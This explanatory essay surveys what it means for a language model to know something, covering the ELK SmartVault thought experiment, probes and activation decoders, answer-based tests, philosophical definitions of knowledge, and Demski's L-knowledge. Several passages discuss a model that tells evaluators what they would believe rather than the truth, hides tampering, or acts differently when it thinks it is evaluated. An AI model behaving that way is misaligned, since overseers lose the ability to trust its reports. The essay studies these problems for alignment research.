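# Latent knowledge in language models: what it means to say that a model knows something

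## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Latent knowledge is what such a model knows, whether or not its output shows it. Researchers say, for instance, that a model knows the answer to a question it got wrong, or that it knows of a flaw in some code and has not mentioned it. There is no settled account of what must be true of a model for such a claim to be correct, and the proposed accounts conflict in actual cases.

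The problem of getting this knowledge out is named after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve. But some sequences of actions could swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. People would then approve the predicted video because it shows a diamond on its pedestal, even though the real diamond would be gone.

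Christiano and colleagues find it natural to say that the predictor knows about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show. But a crude predictor that always forecast an undisturbed diamond would also be right about this video. The case for knowledge is much stronger if the predictor also gets similar cases right, such as one where the robber's fake screen tears an hour after the theft. A predictor whose forecasts follow details like that must contain information about them, and the owners would like to use that information to find out whether the diamond is still there.

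### Weights, activations, scores and decoders

A network contains only numbers. A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by other numbers, adds up the results and applies some simple further operations. It also mixes numbers from other tokens into each token's list, then passes the new lists to the next layer.

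The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction makes the model's predictions less wrong, and repeats this a huge number of times. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The lists that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software running the model picks a token, often the one with the highest score. The printed answer doesn't show these scores. A model that answers "Lyon" when someone asks for the capital of France may have given "Paris" a score only slightly lower. The difference between the two scores is called the logit margin.

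A decoder is any procedure that takes a network's internals and returns an answer to a question. Many decoders are very simple, such as the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect the activations a₁, …, aₙ that a model computes on many statements and label each statement true or false. They then fit multipliers w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b so that the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones.

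A decoder can also be a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a decoder that turns activations into English. One copy of Claude describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. On a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated 26% of the time that Claude thought it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch an error like this by checking the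 text, but a false description of Claude's thoughts is much harder to catch because there is no independent record of what the activations mean.

### Facts about the input and standing facts

The predictor's knowledge of the theft concerns one scene. When people say that a model knows the capital of Poland, they mean something that is true before the model receives any input. The two claims need different evidence. Because the weights are the same for every input, a fact about the present input can only show up in the activations. Standing facts have to be in the weights, since activations are temporary. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these two stores "activation memory" and "parametric memory". According to a survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), activations usually serve for a session at most, while a change to the weights can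 alter what a model does in every later session.

To answer a question from memory, the network has to retrieve a fact stored in its weights and represent it in its activations. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. It activated a representation of Dallas being in Texas, connected it to another of Austin being the capital of Texas, and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The weights stored the facts about states and capitals, and the activations represented Texas only while Claude was answering that question.

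A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across all the countries tested, the models gave the memorised capital only about 30% of the time. This doesn't show that the weights lacked the rest, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the capitals when the false statement was removed. But several of the smaller models could not say who wrote any of the books they were asked about, even when nothing in the prompt misled them, so when they repeated the prompt's false answer they had no stored one to override. A model's repetition of a false answer therefore doesn't show whether it has stored another. In one model, rephrasing the question changed the share of memorised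 answers by 95 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust any single prompt as a measure of what the weights hold.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary questions that contain no false statement, and concludes that the strongest models fail mainly at recalling facts they have stored. These failures are most common with rare facts and with questions that reverse the direction in which the model learned the fact. So when a decoder finds no trace of a fact in the activations for one question, this shows that the network did not recall the fact for that question, but the weights may still store it.

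### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

Suppose the owners of the SmartVault train a reporter, a decoder that reads the predictor's internals and answers questions in human terms. They show it scenes simple enough that people can be sure what happened, and reward it for giving the same answers people give. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters this training might produce.

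The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The predictor might, for example, keep a record of what occupies every point in space, while people think in coarser categories such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's record and reports which category its position falls under. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

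| What happens in the vault | A person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves an obviously crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Only scenes like those in the top three rows can go into the training set, because nobody can supply a correct label for the bottom one. Both reporters answer correctly on every scene that people can label correctly, so training on those labels doesn't favour either reporter. Adding a million more checkable scenes wouldn't change this, because people can check an answer only where their own conclusion is right, and there a machine that reproduces their conclusion is right too. Careless labelling favours the wrong reporter,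 the human simulator, which copies people's mistakes, and penalizes the direct translator for avoiding them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. The indifference condition is important. The theorem rules out a guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone, but leaves room for methods that look inside the network, such as decoders.

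Friedl and colleagues also clear up an ambiguity in the word "latent". They use it to mean that the fact is latent for whoever is asking. This can happen even when the asker has the same data as the system being asked. In their example, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can make out shapes in them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) implements the SmartVault as thousands of short Python programs, in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. Some lines of code act as a robber and others as a protector. Three checks replace the camera: they measure the shine and the hardness of the contents and look for the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. In one tampered program, the robber removes the diamond, a rock left behind passes the hardness check, and altered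 code fakes the other two results. A model learns to predict all three readings, including fakes. The task is then to turn this model into a detector of real diamonds without any correct labels for the programs where tampering might occur. Simple fine-tuning can instead produce a small-scale human simulator, a model that predicts whether the three readings will look good. The techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

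Language models that answer questions raise the same difficulty. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates it, a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs suit what an evaluator can observe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, points to a cause that is present from the start. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. Asking a model is therefore an unreliable way to learn what it knows.

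### Information in Shannon's sense

An obvious reply is to skip the asking and check whether the activations contain the information. The standard measure of that comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon information about X is the amount by which seeing something reduces uncertainty about X. Someone who thinks the diamond is equally likely to be present or gone is one bit short of knowing. A guard who is always right supplies the whole bit by answering yes or no. A guard who gives the wrong answer 11% of the time supplies about half a bit, and a coin toss supplies nothing. In symbols, the information that A carries about X is

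I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A),

where H(X), the uncertainty, is −Σ p log₂ p over the possible values of X, and H(X | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing A.

Shannon information takes no account of the work needed to extract the answer. If we scramble the pixels of a photograph of the pedestal by a fixed, reversible rule, the result carries exactly as much Shannon information about the diamond as the original, although nobody could see a diamond in it. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can never carry more Shannon information about the diamond than the input does. If the video and the actions determine whether the diamond is still there, the input already carries the full bit before the first layer runs. By this measure, a predictor that has worked out that the diamond was stolen has no more information about the theft than the raw input file, so an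 account of knowledge must add something that distinguishes the two.

There are four main proposals for what to add. Under the simplest, a model knows whatever it answers correctly, perhaps after many attempts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), for example, credits a model with latent knowledge of a term if even one of 50 sampled answers is right. The second requires a short, fast program that can read the fact from the network, which is the idea behind Abram Demski's definition of L-knowledge. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) uses a related definition that counts whatever an algorithm with a fixed computing budget can extract from a model's probabilities. The third keeps Shannon's idea but counts only the information that a limited family of decoders can use. The fourth requires that the network itself act on the information, as do some of the informal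 criteria in the SmartVault report. Which proposal we choose determines whether we describe a model that answers wrongly as hiding a fact, lacking it or having lost it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) could tell hiding from lacking by reading activations. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, the reading fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer, so by that test the model had lost the fact. But light retraining can bring back some of what unlearning removed, and someone who counts the answers a model gives after a little retraining could reply that the fact had remained in the weights.

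## Knowledge as giving the right answer

On the simplest account, a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer when asked. Teachers test pupils in the same way. Anyone with access to the model and an answer key can run the test or repeat it to check the result. The tester needs no theory of what activations represent and no access to the weights, which many developers keep private. The same test can also compare systems whose internals have nothing in common.

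Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) relied on that last advantage in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which compared language models with databases that store facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if, given a sentence with a gap such as "Dante was born in ___", it ranked the right word above every other word in a list of about 21,000. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, did this for 32.3% of the facts in their largest collection, averaged over 41 relations such as "capital of". A conventional system scored 33.8%, even when given the Wikipedia sentences that contained the answers and help matching the names.

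Petroni and colleagues regarded these scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because they wrote only one sentence pattern for each relation and another might have worked better. But the scores are a lower bound only if every right answer reflects knowledge. A rule that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might simply have learned which names tend to occur together. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that BERT could guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording, and that its accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. The score can therefore be too low because of a poorly worded sentence or too high because of correct guesses, and it doesn't show which effect is larger.

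Counting only the top answer also counts near misses as failures. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost equal probabilities but ranked Rome first, so its answer was marked wrong. Over the whole collection, the right word was among its top ten answers about 60% of the time.

Developers still measure stored knowledge by counting right answers, though they choose the questions more carefully. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong labels and near-duplicates from an earlier OpenAI test to make *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short questions. In the stored-knowledge test from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), each question is about a single fact that Wikipedia states explicitly, because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, uses *SimpleQA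 Verified* and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The third grade matters because a model can decline to answer. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose one model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 45 right, for a score of 45%. Another attempts only 60 and gets 42 right, so its shares are 42% and 70% and its score is 52.5%. The second model scores higher despite giving three fewer right answers. Discouraging guessing this way is sensible, but it makes F1 a measure of caution as well as knowledge.

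### How many right answers does it take?

If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, the result of a single test depends on the wording the tester chose. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses several versions of each of Petroni's sentences, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does the same for full questions. It uses automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and it turns off random sampling so that any change in the answer comes from the wording. Both papers count right answers in three ways.

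| Model and test | Right on the standard wording | Right on at least one wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, gap-filling | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

BERT-large does better here than in the original test, partly because Elazar and colleagues let it choose only among plausible answers, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. But for both models, the share of facts counted as known roughly doubles when the model has to answer correctly for at least one wording rather than for every wording.

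Faghih and colleagues call the "at least one" figure an upper bound on latent knowledge, and the "every wording" figure reliable knowledge. A model can meet the "at least one" standard by luck. If it guessed blindly among four answers, with a fresh guess for each of nine wordings, it would be right at least once 92% of the time. Repeated sampling has the same weakness. A model with a 2% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt has a 64% chance of giving it at least once in 50 attempts. Blind guessing succeeds much less often on questions that ask for a name or a date, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap for GPT-4.1. But a model that has narrowed the answer down to a few candidates will often give the right one eventually, and it seems odd to say that it knew the answer all along.

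Consistent guesses can also meet the strict standard. Elazar and colleagues tested a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation. Its answers never changed with the wording, and it was right on every wording 23.1% of the time, not far behind BERT-large.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* offers the most careful behavioural definition so far. For each question q, the model gives eight answers. The grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones together. If Q is the set of questions about a fact, then

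the model knows the fact ⇔ g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

Q contains four questions. Two follow the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Requiring most of the eight answers to be correct rules out most lucky guesses, and requiring success on all four questions rules out knowledge that depends on the wording.

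By this definition, the strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, did not know a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, the figure fell to 11 or 12%. Their difficulty with reverse questions disappeared when the test offered a choice of answers. So whether a model knows which band played at the Boardwalk can depend on whether it can reason first and whether the question lists the band's name. A defender of the behavioural account needs some basis other than the model's answers for deciding which of these conditions count.

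*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. This is compatible with the results of Faghih and colleagues, because the comparisons concern overall performance, where Faghih and colleagues found little change too. When they replaced GPT-4.1's answer to each original question with its most common answer across all wordings, accuracy moved only from 38.3% to 38.4%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. 11.3% of the answers that had been right became wrong, and 7.2% of the others became right. Average accuracy can therefore be a good measure of how much a model knows without reliably showing whether it knows any particular fact.

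Some researchers treat disagreements between a model's answers as evidence. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tests models by asking for the same fact alone and as part of a longer request. If both answers are wrong, the result is counted as a gap in the model's knowledge, but if only one is wrong, it is counted as a failure to retrieve something the model has stored. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses inconsistency across paraphrases as a practical signal, on the grounds that it is hard to determine directly whether a model truly knows a fact. This is a reasonable way to find unreliable answers, but it does not define knowledge.

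### Five definitions from philosophy

Paraphrases test a single fact, but a model can get that fact right and still fail on others that ought to go with it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights already test for this. After they change Messi's team, they check whether the model's answers about his league and the country he lives in also change.

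Philosophers have long debated what turns a true belief into knowledge. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) explains the traditional analysis, in which a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions are not enough, and *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) applies this point to work on language models. In a well-known example, John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field. It is actually a dog, but there is a real sheep in the field that he can't see. His belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and justified, but he is right only by luck.

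Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from philosophers and restated each for language models. In their version, a model believes a claim if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. As an example, they tested the claim that platypuses are mammals on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs.

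Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but he argues that nobody can believe a claim in isolation, so a lucky guess doesn't count as a belief. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to say that a model knows a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3 fails this test because it accepts that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs.

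Fierro and colleagues cite Robert Nozick for justified true belief, which is surprising because he is best known for a rival account. On that account, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Under Fierro and colleagues' definition, a model knows something if its belief is true and someone can at least partly interpret how the model reached it, for example by tracing the answer to training text or by following the model's reasoning. When they asked Llama-3 to explain step by step, it listed what mammals have in common, noted that platypuses are unusual in laying eggs, and concluded that platypuses are still mammals. Fierro and colleagues accept this as knowledge, provided that someone checks the steps. However, a correct explanation written on request may not describe what produced the original answer.

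Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and that belief is an attempt to know, so it is a mistake to define knowledge as belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues apply this view to language models by requiring that a "knowledge bank" in the model contain the claim. If the bank is whatever the model outputs, Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals, but it would also know any falsehood it produced. If the bank is a separate part of the network, researchers have to find it first, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. They advise against using this definition.

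Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that comes from acts of intellectual virtue, in which the person aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. John's belief about the sheep is not knowledge under this definition, because his care in looking is not what made him right. For a model, the cause of the belief must be "motivated only by truthfulness". One could test this by tracing the platypus answer to reliable training text and showing that the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text. Fierro and colleagues suggest such a test but did not carry it out for the platypus, so it is still unknown whether the model's answer counts as knowledge in Zagzebski's sense.

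J. L. Austin gives a practical account, in which knowledge is belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions. Fierro and colleagues treat this as a relaxed version of Sartwell's definition. The relaxed version covers only relevant consequences, and the model only has to get them right with high probability, say above 0.95. Llama-3 meets it because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and will rarely lead the model to a wrong prediction.

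In the formal versions below, M is the model, p is the claim and Bp means that M believes p. B⁺p is Sartwell's stronger kind of belief:

B⁺p ⇔ Bp, and Bq for every q that follows from p, and there is no q such that Bq and q implies not-p.

| Philosopher | M knows p if and only if | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | p is true and B⁺p | No |
| Nozick | p is true, Bp, and M or its inference to p is partly interpretable | Yes, if the steps are correct |
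| Williamson | M's knowledge bank includes p | Depends on what the bank is |
| Zagzebski | p is true, Bp, and only truthfulness motivates M's cause for believing p | Open |
| Austin | p is probably true with B⁺p, and so is each relevant q that M believes if it believes p | Yes |

The "no" in the first row counts less against the model than it seems to, because it depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a law without exceptions. Many people who know what a platypus is would answer the same question in the same way. No human could satisfy Sartwell's definition as Fierro and colleagues formalize it, since someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them. Austin's definition avoids this problem, but someone must then decide which consequences are relevant. For example, Messi's home doesn't follow logically from his team, since he could live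 in another city and commute. A model that gets his home wrong has not contradicted itself, so the mistake can count against it under Austin's definition but not under Sartwell's.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, of whom 50.4% were philosophers and 36.2% were computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about knowledge, one for each definition, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Philosophers most often accepted Zagzebski's definition, which 62% of them and 57% of computer scientists rated 4 or 5. Justified true belief was accepted by 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Among philosophers, 49% rejected true belief with a 1 or 2, while 52% of computer scientists accepted it. Both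 groups rejected Williamson's definition most often, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreeing with it. Austin's definition was rejected by 60% of philosophers and 36% of computer scientists.

When the survey asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). These are the opinions of a small group of volunteers about the models of 2024. The ratings of the definitions are weak evidence too, because the story was about a human scientist and the statement for true belief left out the requirement of coherence. Still, the results are a difficulty for the behavioural account, because Zagzebski's definition, which had the broadest support, depends on why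 the model gives its answer, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Researchers can test Sartwell's and Austin's definitions by asking more questions and measuring confidence.

### What Alice is thinking

All of this assumes that someone can ask the model the question. Suppose that developers train a model to predict what a woman named Alice will say next, comparing its predictions with what she actually says until it is very accurate. A good way to predict Alice's words is to keep track of her thoughts, so the model may contain a detailed representation of them. But it only outputs the words it predicts she will say, so nobody can find out what she is thinking by asking it.

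AI alignment researchers call information of this kind inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can check it themselves, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies some checkable information would also supply this information correctly. For instance, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. Information that meets neither condition is inaccessible. The second condition is of limited use, because a model can also answer new questions wrongly, and people who cannot check its answers cannot tell whether it has.

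The developers could reward the model for plausible and consistent descriptions of Alice's thoughts, but they would face the problem of the human simulator again. A model that represents people accurately enough to predict Alice can probably also predict which descriptions its trainers will like. Learning to give those descriptions may be simpler for the model than learning to translate its representation of her thoughts into English.

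So the model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail and still give no right answers about them. On the behavioural account, it does not know what Alice is thinking. That is hard to accept if the model uses its representation of her thoughts to predict her.

A defender of the behavioural account can reply that the developers asked the wrong question. Although the model can't state what Alice is thinking, it can predict what she would say to a close friend, or to a stranger who offered her money for the truth. Enough correct predictions will reveal most of what the model represents about her thoughts. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover a thought that Alice would never tell anyone, and the developers can only check predictions about situations they can create.

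Experiments support the idea that better questions reveal more. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that a more varied set of prompts significantly raised BERT's scores on Petroni's test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models built to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not otherwise recall when they were allowed to reason before answering. The paper suggests that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If so, when experimenters find answers in the activations that the model does not give, they may just not have tried enough prompts. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, avoid fixed questions because these test only what somebody thought to ask. They prompt models to tell everything they know about each of 10,000 subjects and check the statements against reference texts.

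But attempts to improve how questions are asked have had mixed results. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that breaking questions into smaller ones made weaker models substantially more accurate, while frontier models gained little or got worse. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4o gave fewer right answers when it paraphrased first.

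The more serious difficulty is that someone has to recognise the right answer. GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of the questions correctly on at least one wording, but picking out the wordings that worked requires an answer key. Someone without a key could take the most common answer across all the wordings and would be right 38.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as someone who had asked each question once. The owners of the SmartVault have no answer key for the scenes that worry them, so even if they questioned the predictor in a hundred ways and one of them produced the truth, they would not know which answer to believe.

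## Knowledge as what a short program can read from the network

Asking a model questions stops being useful once nobody can recognise the right answer. The other accounts define knowledge by what is inside the network. Under the least demanding one, a system knows about X if its internal state carries information about X in Shannon's sense, whether or not anyone can use that information.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defended a related but stricter view. He held that a signal carries information about a condition if its properties depend lawfully on that condition, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the temperature. Perceptual knowledge, for him, is an internal state that depends on such information and has a matching content. The bare version of the view drops the requirement about content, which makes it easy to apply to a machine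 nobody understands, because one only has to measure the information.

### Computer cases, rocks and go-karts

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts, Alex Flint (2021) looked for a purely physical account of what must be true of a region of matter, such as one part of the inside of a sealed shipping container, for knowledge to be accumulating there. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), illustrates the practical motive with a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly builds up knowledge of how the people in its home behave. The owners would want to find out, but questioning the machine would not help if it might deceive them.

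Information is a better account of knowledge than resemblance, which Flint dismissed first because a map in a computer's memory looks nothing like the coast it describes. A computer with a camera in the container could be programmed to find an object and record its position. If the program runs many times with the object in different places, the contents of the memory will vary with the position, and an observer can measure how closely they do so without understanding how the computer stores numbers.

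But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case and disturbs a few of its electrons. Someone with fine enough instruments could work out the object's position from those disturbances, so the case may carry as much information about it as the computer does. In Flint's other counterexample, a computer examines its own processor under an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram. It seems to be learning something, but by this measure it already had complete information about itself, because the state of any object, even a rock, leaves no uncertainty about the state of that same object.

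One can object that the marks on the case are too noisy to count, because many other things disturb the same electrons. An observer who doesn't know what those things were can't recover the position, just as nobody can recover a message after someone has added an unknown random number to it. This objection may work for computer cases, but it doesn't work for neural networks. The execution trace, the full record of a network's computation on one input, has no such noise, and because it includes the input, it determines everything the input determines.

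Flint tried two repairs. One counts only information in a digital layer, such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory. This excludes the rock and the case, but it implies that a computer that records everything and analyses nothing knows more than a person who forgets what she saw and remembers how things work. The other, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), proposes to measure knowledge by how much performance suffers when the situation is changed at the last moment. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turn for a right-hand bend would do worse if the bend were suddenly swapped for a left-hand one than if it had approached the left-hand bend normally, because it had already committed itself. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well either way. Adding a hard drive that records every sensor reading would not change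 how the crude go-kart drives, so the recordings correctly do not count as knowledge under this test.

In the counterexample to this revised definition, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, and then the ship sinks with the crew and the map aboard. Nobody ever acts on the map, but it would be strange to deny that the crew gained knowledge while drawing it. Flint ended the series dissatisfied with all four definitions.

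Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, replied that it is better to start from very basic definitions and build up. Demski says an object knows about something whenever it carries information about it. This includes rocks, and Demski calls the result "little baby panpsychism" without meaning that rocks are conscious. The definition of know-how is equally basic, so a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns if experience improves its know-how with respect to some goal, and information is accessible, relative to that goal, if it contributes to the improvement. An event near a sleeping person may leave information in them by rearranging a few of their cells, but that information is not accessible because it makes no difference to anything they try to do.

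Flint liked the simplicity of this but pointed out that someone now has to define a goal. The two agree that the rock has the information but lacks whatever would make it useful, and they differ over which of these to call knowledge. For the SmartVault, usefulness is what counts, since the owners already have the information in the video and the actions.

### Dominoes, an encrypted book and water demons

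In 2022 Demski returned to the question with the SmartVault in mind. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however much computation the direct translator needed. Demski thought this was hopeless without some limit on computation, and looked for a definition of knowledge that would set one. Demski proposed three levels of knowledge, from the loosest to the strictest.

At the most generous level, the predictor's activity means whatever anyone could infer from it. *ELK Thought Dump*, an earlier post by Demski, describes this inference. An observer starts with probabilities for the ways the world might be and for how the predictor would behave in each. The observer then updates these probabilities on the predictor's execution trace and reads off how likely it is that the diamond is still in the vault. With unlimited computing power, such an observer draws every conclusion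 that the trace supports. If the trace shows how someone has set up a roomful of dominoes, the observer also works out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did. The extra answers would not harm the vault's owners, because the danger is in knowing less than the predictor. But they are not part of the predictor's knowledge, and computing them all would take more computing power than anyone has.

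The middle level counts only what someone could work out with little computation. Demski gives the example of a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary method of sorting lists that is faster than any real one. If you own the book and are asked to speed up a list-sorting program, you can look up the method and use it, so in a practical sense you know how to write SuperSort. If your copy is encrypted and you have no key, you will have to try something else. Yet the encrypted copy, like the scrambled photograph of the pedestal, may carry just as much Shannon information as the readable one. Demski suggests that knowing something means that a version of you computationally close to the real one could report it.

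The strictest level requires the predictor to know what it knows. Suppose a man believes that water consists of tiny demons, but all his predictions about water agree with chemistry. A close variant of him could answer questions about water as a chemist would, so he knows the chemistry at the middle level, but not at the strictest level, because he is unaware that he knows it. Demski thinks the strictest level might be enough to deal with deception, on the grounds that a system can deceive us only if it knows that a close variant of itself could tell the truth. This level might also limit how hard the right translation is to find, not only how hard it is to run. But Demski had no idea how to define it.

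### The definition of L-knowledge

The middle level does have a provisional definition, which Demski calls L-knowledge. L is a budget. Take a program that is K bits long. It receives the predictor's execution trace, runs for T steps and outputs two bits. The first bit is 1 if the program can decide X from this trace and 0 if it can't. The second bit gives the value of X, for example 1 if the diamond is in the vault. Then

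X is L-known in a situation if and only if some program with K + log₂ T < L outputs 1 as its first bit in that situation, where K is the program's length in bits and T is its running time.

Whenever the first bit is 1, in this situation or any other, the second bit has to be correct.

The first bit is included because a predictor may know something only in some situations. Suppose it tracks the diamond while the lights are on but not in the dark. Without the first bit, a program would have to give the right answer in the dark too. No program could, so the predictor would never count as knowing where the diamond is. The first bit lets a program give no answer in the dark and still report what the predictor knows in the light.

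A simpler definition, requiring only a short program that gives the right answer in the situation at hand, would imply that the predictor knows the answer to every yes-or-no question. A program that always prints 1 and a program that always prints 0 are both very short, and one of them must be right. Under Demski's definition, the program that always prints 1 fails if there is any situation in which it gives an answer about X and X is false. A program can still satisfy the definition, though, by detecting one particular situation and printing a stored answer for it.

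### Why time enters as a logarithm

Some of Flint's readers had already suggested measuring the decoder. In a comment on Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson proposed comparing the shortest program that outputs a fact from scratch with the shortest program that outputs it when given the object that supposedly contains the knowledge. The length of the shortest program that produces something is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Thompson soon saw that the problem with this measure is that it ignores how long the program takes to run.

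A measure of how hard it is to read knowledge from a network should increase with both the length and the running time of the program that reads it. For example, a program that tries every possible encryption key until readable text appears can be very short, so if only length counted, an encrypted book would be almost as easy to read as an unencrypted one. Counting only time would have the same problem, because a fast program can contain the key, or an enormous table of answers that somebody else worked out.

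L-knowledge borrows its cost from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : program p outputs x }.

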